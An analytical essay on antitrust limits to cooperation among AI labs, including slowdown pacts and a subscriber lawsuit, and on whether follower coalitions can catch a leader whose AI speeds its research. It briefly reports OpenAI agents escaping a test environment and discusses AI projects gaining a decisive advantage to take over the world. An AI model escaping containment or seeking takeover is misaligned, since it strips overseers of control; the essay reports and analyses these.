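Safety alone is not a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices replied that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Labs that agreed to slow down would face the same problem if they argued that competition itself had become dangerous.

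### A shared open model

A court would almost certainly judge the Nemotron Coalition's jointly trained open model by its effects. Most of these look good for customers, who get another model for free.

Courts have been unsympathetic to competitors hurt by a free product. Daniel Wallace, a programmer who wanted to sell an operating system, sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell for conspiring to give Linux away. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2006 because low prices benefit customers and nobody could later raise the price of software that anyone may copy. It concluded that open-source software had "nothing to fear from the antitrust laws". An open-weight model with a similarly permissive licence should be about as safe.

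The side terms could cause more trouble. Members might promise not to train competing models, agree on prices for products built on the shared model, or tell each other their launch dates at meetings. Nothing in the announced plans suggests any of this.

Felstead (2025) recounts in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that, until 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that collaboration between competitors could make products cheaper or bring them to market sooner. Their guidelines said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. As sellers of models, Mistral, Cursor and the others would easily have stayed under the 20% limit, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together would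 have exceeded it. Because of market share, an alliance of small followers is legally easier than one that includes the leader, whatever the purpose of either.

### Joint lobbying

Antitrust law lets competitors ask the government for almost anything, including rules that would ruin another company. This protection is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply, even if the railroads' only aim was to destroy the truckers as competitors.

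The doctrine covers the July letter on open models, the petition on pacing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported lobbying to have their competitors' models tested. A court won't consider whether the motive was selfish, so lobbying for regulation that raises a rival's costs is one of the safest ways to attack a leader.

Lobbying is protected from antitrust law only if it is aimed at a government and is not a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit brought only to burden a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit paid for 230 people to attend a private standards association's meeting and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court did not treat this as protected lobbying, although many states copied the association's code into law. AI companies that write safety standards through an industry body run a similar risk if they pack the body to exclude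 a competitor's product.

Official approval gives companies limited protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme on the grounds that federal officials knew about it and had encouraged it. President Trump's presence at the signing of the White House accord would not protect the signatories if they began discussing release dates at their regular meetings.

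### Security information, and who gets it

The antitrust risk depends most on the kind of information competitors exchange. They learn little about each other's prices or plans from a description of a software flaw or an attacker's methods, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of such information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a lab's training schedule, spare computing capacity or next launch date is much riskier.

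The exchange on distillation that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began in the spring is somewhere in between. Sharing information about how the copying works looks like ordinary security cooperation. An agreement to cut off the same customers would start to look like a boycott, though each lab could safely decide to cut them off on its own. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, wouldn't comment on the exchange beyond saying that his staff monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

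A security partnership can also harm the companies it leaves out. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave a preview to more than 40 companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. They could use it only to find and fix flaws.

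Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the project could break Section 1. Google could use Mythos to repair its browser while smaller competitors couldn't, which might leave them more exposed once attackers got a similar model. CrowdStrike had a tool that smaller security firms lacked. The project also did not include OpenAI, Meta or Oracle, and it was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies counted as critical. Singh also worried that 40 powerful companies exchanging technical data in private might start to behave alike in other ways.

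The harm Singh describes is plausible. Companies left out have to pay more for the same security, which is another way of raising rivals' costs. But Singh's suggestion that the arrangement might be illegal outright seems too strong. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally treated boycotts as illegal outright only when the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. A seller acting alone can usually choose its customers, so a plaintiff would have a hard case if Anthropic drew up the list by itself. The case would be much stronger if Google or CrowdStrike had a say in keeping competitors off it.

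Under the rule of reason, Anthropic could argue that wider access would have helped attackers, and that outsiders also benefit when a partner fixes software they use. A small security firm could answer that admitting it on the same conditions as CrowdStrike would have been a less restrictive way to get the same protection. The longer the exclusivity lasted, the harder it would be for Anthropic to justify excluding the firm.

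### An agreement to slow development

An agreement to improve products more slowly resembles an agreement to make fewer of them, which courts usually condemn outright. In the closest American precedent, the Justice Department accused the big car makers in 1969 of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies settled that year, before trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

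Labs would argue for the rule of reason. Courts condemn agreements outright only when long experience shows that agreements of that kind almost always harm competition, and no court has experience with a pact to prevent an AI disaster. The form of the agreement would also matter. Labs could defend a rule that no lab releases a model until it passes certain tests, which is a kind of product standard that courts often accept, much more easily than a rule that no lab trains a larger model before July, which limits output.

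Even under the rule of reason, labs have to connect an agreement's safety benefits to competition. A standard can help competition if it lets customers trust products they would otherwise be afraid to buy. But a slowdown that prevented a catastrophe would mostly benefit people who aren't customers, and American courts have no clear way to count that benefit. One antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that weighing such benefits was beyond the expertise of the competition agencies and perhaps ruled out by *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Another pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

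Labs can lawfully achieve some of the benefits of cooperation by copying one another's safety measures, as OpenAI did with outside evaluators. But before starting a long pause, a lab would want some assurance that the others will follow, and any assurance strong enough to persuade it would also be good evidence of an agreement.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country, as Huamani reported. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

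The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages, which the law allows in private antitrust cases. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements controlled its safety.

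The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the offer, the approving replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance, and the confirmation was Chris Lehane's statement on 15 September that OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

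The plaintiffs also cite the executives' remarks about antitrust law. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a waiver, and the plaintiffs say this shows he knew the risk. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and they treat this as evidence of intent. The inference is weak, since a company that asks permission may just be cautious. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even for an exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That avoids a conflict with the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which generally protects lobbying from antitrust liability, although judges can sometimes admit lobbying as evidence of a company's purpose.

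These are all allegations. The companies didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, and by early December no news outlet appeared to have reported a ruling or a formal defence. The companies will probably deny any agreement and argue that nobody can know how good Claude or Gemini would have been without the alleged deal. Some may try to move their customers' claims to arbitration.

ChatGPT users sued Microsoft for allegedly weakening OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal gives some encouragement to labs that want to cooperate, but it is little guide to how a court would treat a pact among competitors, because the case was about a supply contract.

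Damages could be large even if each subscriber lost little. Suppose 30 million Americans pay $20 a month and a slowdown made the service worth 5% less to them for six months. Each would lose $6, or $180 million in total, and trebling would raise that to $540 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the losing defendants.

### Can public replies amount to an agreement?

Rivals can break antitrust law by acting together on an invitation, even if there is no proof that they discussed the plan with each other. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy against film distributors on this basis. A cinema chain had sent eight of them the same letter, with all eight names at the top, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each knew that the others had received it, and they then changed their terms in much the same way.

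The labs' September statements were much vaguer. Amodei didn't commit Anthropic to any speed, and none of the replies included a date, a model size or a length for a pause. Altman's remark about not waiting concerned "the work of providing this confidence" in AI safety, which needn't mean slowing down. Since 2007 plaintiffs have had to present facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour isn't enough if each company might have chosen it independently.

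A dispute about airline baggage fees is probably the best guide. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but preferred not to do so before Delta, its larger competitor. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. A judge let passengers' collusion claims go ahead in 2010. The airlines won after years of evidence-gathering, because the evidence fitted independent decisions at least as well as collusion. The passengers had more evidence than the subscribers do, since they could cite a specific fee that both airlines had introduced.

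The subscribers need to show that a deal slowed development or was about to. OpenAI paused training in late September, according to Fortune, but its agents had just escaped from a test environment again, which is reason enough for a lab to pause without a deal.

Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence that the companies agreed on something. But it described cooperation on safety, which may be lawful, and didn't mention SpaceXAI. The claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would be a serious restraint of trade, looks weak based on the executives' public statements alone.

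Private messages could change that. The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began to take shape months before September (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). An earlier start would make the essay less important as an offer but give the plaintiffs' lawyers more meetings to ask about.

### Permission in advance

Companies that want to cooperate can describe their plan to the Justice Department, which may reply with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. Singh thinks such a letter could have set limits on Project Glasswing, for example on how long the exclusivity lasted, what information members exchanged and whether they used Mythos to improve their commercial products. The department can act quickly, as it did early in the Covid-19 pandemic when it cleared several joint efforts by medical suppliers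 to produce and distribute protective equipment and medicines.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gives more durable protection. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture by its effects, and if its members notify the government within 90 days, anyone who sues them can recover only actual damages, not triple. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and to standards organisations, but not the companies that take part in them, in 2004. Joint safety tests and a jointly trained open model could probably qualify. But the act excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research, as a pact to slow capability research would.

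The Defense Production Act, the least discussed route to lawful cooperation, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Participants get a defence against antitrust claims, provided the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive option would not work.

| Protection | Who has to act | Effect on private lawsuits | Could it cover a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
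| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | Only against a suit by the department, which could change its mind |
| 1984 research act | The companies, by filing a notice | Judged by effects; single damages | Almost certainly not |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President and attorney general | A defence to antitrust claims | Perhaps, if officials tied it to national defence |
| New exemption | Congress | Whatever Congress decides | Yes, if Congress wrote it that way |

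Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman's reply is compatible with this, though the two are often contrasted. Labs can compare tests and report incidents to one another now, as Altman wanted, but Amodei thought they needed legal protection to discuss matters such as how fast each should go. Miller, a lawyer, partly supports Altman in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

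Amodei's wording doesn't specify who would issue the waiver. An agency can promise not to sue, but it can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, so preventing the Buist case would have required a waiver backed by statute.

Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). No such exemption was law when the subscribers sued. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Felstead's general argument for such laws is that fear of a lawsuit can stop useful cooperation even when the lawsuit would fail.

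The administration was hostile to Amodei's request. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because regulation keeps new competitors out and the exemption lets existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. By October officials were calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse".

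Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable as a general rule, but Anthropic was interested in the subject before it took the lead. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which the company, then far behind OpenAI in revenue, asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law already allowed. Most of the experts who wrote for the Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but supported roughly what Anthropic had requested, saying that guidance or a prompt business review letter would help. That would probably be enough for testing and incident reports, but it wouldn't be enough for a pause, because labs that stopped work for a year relying on a letter could still face a class action.

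### Where European law differs

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids competitors to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this rule because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. (Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.) The Commission didn't have to prove that buyers had paid more or received worse cars.

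Illegal coordination is also easier to establish under European law, which covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. A company that receives a competitor's plans and stays silent may have to show that it didn't act on them. Public statements can count too. In 2016, 14 container shipping lines changed how they announced price increases after the Commission objected that the announcements might help them coordinate. The September replies would therefore be riskier under EU law than under US law, and Zuckerberg's public refusal to join would help Meta more.

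Companies can still defend a restrictive agreement in Europe by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient machines, partly because less pollution would benefit society. An agreement not to release AI models that fail a safety test looks much like the washing-machine agreement. A general limit on the speed of research looks more like the diesel cartel, and the labs would have to persuade the Commission that no milder restriction would achieve the same goal.

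## Can an alliance of followers catch a leader that uses AI to do its research?

Competitors that want to pool their research have to agree on terms, decide who pays and get their lawyers' approval, which can take many months. They may not have that long if the leading lab's models are speeding up its own research. Good models write code and run experiments, which helps the lab build better models that help even more. A follower with weaker models gets less help and may fall further behind while it negotiates, so three followers that could beat the leader together today might not be able to next year.

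By contrast, the success of Windows brought Microsoft money and customers, but it did little to make Microsoft's programmers work faster than Sun's.

### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data as the company prepared to sell shares.

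Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

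METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's AI is adding to each year what would have been almost ten months of progress at the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work may differ.

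METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic is than OpenAI, Google and the other labs, which also use AI in their research. An alliance's chances of catching up depend on that difference in speed.

Followers also find out late how much AI has sped up the leader's research. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called it plausible that the speed-up was already larger, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

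Competitors would not have learned much from released models either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a jump with Claude Mythos but otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration appears once the data include internal models. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, underestimated it. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

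### How far open models trail

Outsiders can measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a common index and looks up when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

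The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind last summer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. So the acceleration at Anthropic hasn't yet produced a steadily longer lag, at least among public models.

Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for hacking and security skills. Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public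 test, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably more trustworthy.

Followers can stay the same number of months behind a leader while the gap in ability grows. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, and that closed models double that length every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If they doubled every 2.75 months instead and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, their tasks would be about three times as long. However, open models were doubling faster than closed ones in Mozilla's data, every 3.9 months, so followers might still catch up.

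The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. But Moonshot and Amazon each released their models on their own, so the lag is only weak evidence of what a group of followers could achieve. The lag also doesn't account for anything the closed labs have built but not released.

### An older argument about coalitions

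AI safety researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano debated this question in 2019. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) began the debate. A "soft takeoff" is AI progress that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead big enough to let its holder take over the world. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, the source of the starting assumptions in Gan's model of racing labs.

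Kokotajlo reasoned that a great power with a 30-year technological lead during the industrial era could have beaten everyone else. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and a single AI project could plausibly have a lead that long. To the objection that the other projects would unite against the leader, Kokotajlo answered that sharing AI research is harder than running a trade embargo, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

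Christiano disagreed in the comments. He thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and much less from rare insights. Companies also use one another's private inventions by paying for them. A project that kept its inventions to itself would earn less, buy less equipment and fall behind projects that traded. On this view, the rest of the economy already works as a coalition against such a project, without anyone organising it.

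Kokotajlo replied that the leader could use whatever the coalition discovered unless the coalition kept it secret. One company can just about keep its secrets, but a large group contains many people who might leak or sell them. To prevent this, a coalition would need tight central control. Kokotajlo also thought investors or a rich parent company could support a hoarder for several years. He expected some projects to form two or three blocs of nearly equal strength, rather than a single bloc against the leader.

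Their views were closer than they first seemed. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and Kokotajlo agreed.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the main argument because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If the leader makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and the rest are public, its lead in time shrinks as everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several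 years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

Wei Dai's point fits 2026 best. Anthropic sells access to Claude and keeps its methods private, so it gets the revenue that Christiano thought a hoarder would miss. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd 2026) estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If trade makes a company grow faster, trade is currently helping the leader.

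Kokotajlo's correction is more favorable to followers, but only while most progress is public. Research that a lab's own AI does in secret increases the share of progress that is private.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a coalition could lose its advantage. Let "effective resources" mean a lab's computing power, staff and AI help, measured by how much research they produce. The leader has 1 unit and each of three followers has 0.6. The followers combine but lose a fifth of their output to meetings, duplicated work and mistrust. Together they have

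3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44,

so they do 44% more research than the leader.

Now suppose the leader's effective resources grow 10 percentage points a month faster than theirs, compounding continuously. After t months the leader has gained on them by a factor of e^(0.1t). The two sides are level when that factor reaches 1.44, which happens after

ln(1.44) / 0.1 ≈ 3.6 months.

From then on, the leader does more research than all three together.

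The coalition starts behind, so it also needs to catch up within that time. If the followers' resources stay constant, they do 5.25 units of research in 3.6 months and the leader does 4.4. They gain about 0.85 units, which is less than a month of the leader's work at its starting pace. A coalition that began three months behind, roughly where Kimi is, would never catch up.

The table changes one assumption at a time. For leaks, it treats a discovery that both sides have as an advantage to neither.

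| Change to the example | Months until the coalition's advantage is gone | Most ground it can gain, in months of the leader's starting output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Leader grows 5.8 points a month faster, not 10 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Leader grows 2.8 points a month faster | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Followers lose nothing to coordination | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Followers keep 60% of their output, not 80% | 0.8 | Less than 0.1 |
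| Leader learns 20% of the coalition's discoveries | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Coalition learns 20% of the leader's discoveries | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Only two followers combine | Never ahead | None |

Even perfect coordination would not close a three-month gap if the leader kept growing 10 points a month faster. The followers would gain far more if the leader's growth slowed. The coalition has no advantage if it keeps less than 56% of its members' output, or if the leader learns more than about 31% of what the coalition discovers. The leader could also end the contest by offering one member a good separate deal, since the other two would have only 0.96 units between them.

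A difference of 10 points a month looks somewhat pessimistic for the followers, but not absurd. If Anthropic's research speed doubled over a year, its effective resources grew in proportion, and its competitors' speed didn't change, the difference would average 5.8 points a month. If its speed instead grew by METR's lower figure, a factor of 1.4, the difference would be 2.8 points, and the coalition could just about close a three-month gap in thirteen months. Competitors are speeding up too, which would make the difference smaller, but doubling the speed of progress may take more than double the effort, which would make it larger. Todd's revenue figures imply a difference of 8 to 10 points a month, though revenue is only a rough guide to research.

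All these periods start when the coalition begins working at full strength. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition will have taken at least nine months from its announcement to its first model. At 10 points a month, three followers that took that long to organise would start with about 0.59 times the leader's resources.

### What makes research hard to pool

Allied labs would have the most trouble combining their computers to train one very large model. Labs use different computing systems, and software tuned for Google's chips often needs rewriting for Nvidia's. A large training run also needs very fast links between its processors, which SpaceX struggled to provide even between its own data centres. But much AI research consists of smaller experiments that can run separately, so three labs could divide those up and share the results.

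To share results, a lab has to tell competitors things it would normally hide. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, describing it as information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that even a description of its research would help them. Coalition members would have the same worry about each other. Each would be tempted to hold back its best ideas while using everyone else's, and this free-riding could easily push the loss from coordination above a fifth.

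Staff who change labs carry secrets in both directions. Many of the labs are in California, where the law voids most contract terms that stop employees from joining a competitor. If each side learned 20% of the other's discoveries this way, the effects in the example would cancel out, and the coalition's advantage would again last 3.6 months. In practice the leader may gain more, since people like to work for the lab that is ahead. Knowledge also takes time to use. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that a team with the leader's stolen source code could learn to use it as skilfully as the leader within 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months. As AI does more of the research, each person who leaves probably takes a smaller share of that research with them.

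Governments could change the result more than any of this. If a rule stopped the leader's advantage from growing, the coalition in the example would keep its 44% advantage and could close a three-month gap in about seven months. Kokotajlo suggested that a government might instead tax the whole economy to pay for one secretive project, which no group of companies could match. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand METR's full report from Anthropic. Officials would then know how large the lead is, but the report would help followers only if its details became public.

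Followers can get some of the benefit of the leader's AI by paying for it. A lab whose engineers use Claude also works faster, which narrows the gap in growth. But closed labs generally forbid customers to use their products to build competing models, and Anthropic can restrict a customer's access, as it did with Windsurf. Anthropic's own researchers also get each model before customers do, and the labs run their models on far more computing power than ordinary customers can afford. Suppose AI doubles the leader's research output but raises the followers' by only 50%, and the resources in the example don't already include these gains. The coalition would then start with 1.08 times the leader's resources instead of 1.44, and its advantage would last less than a month. Followers can also use distillation to copy some of what a released model can do, but they can't learn from it how the lab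 is building the next one.

Companies that supply the leader could act more directly by withholding computing power. If they withheld enough to cut the leader's effective resources by a fifth, the coalition's starting advantage would rise from 1.44 to 1.8, the same gain as eliminating every coordination loss. Suppliers that agreed to do this together could face a boycott case. SpaceX could act alone, but its 90 days' notice would take up most of the 3.6 months.
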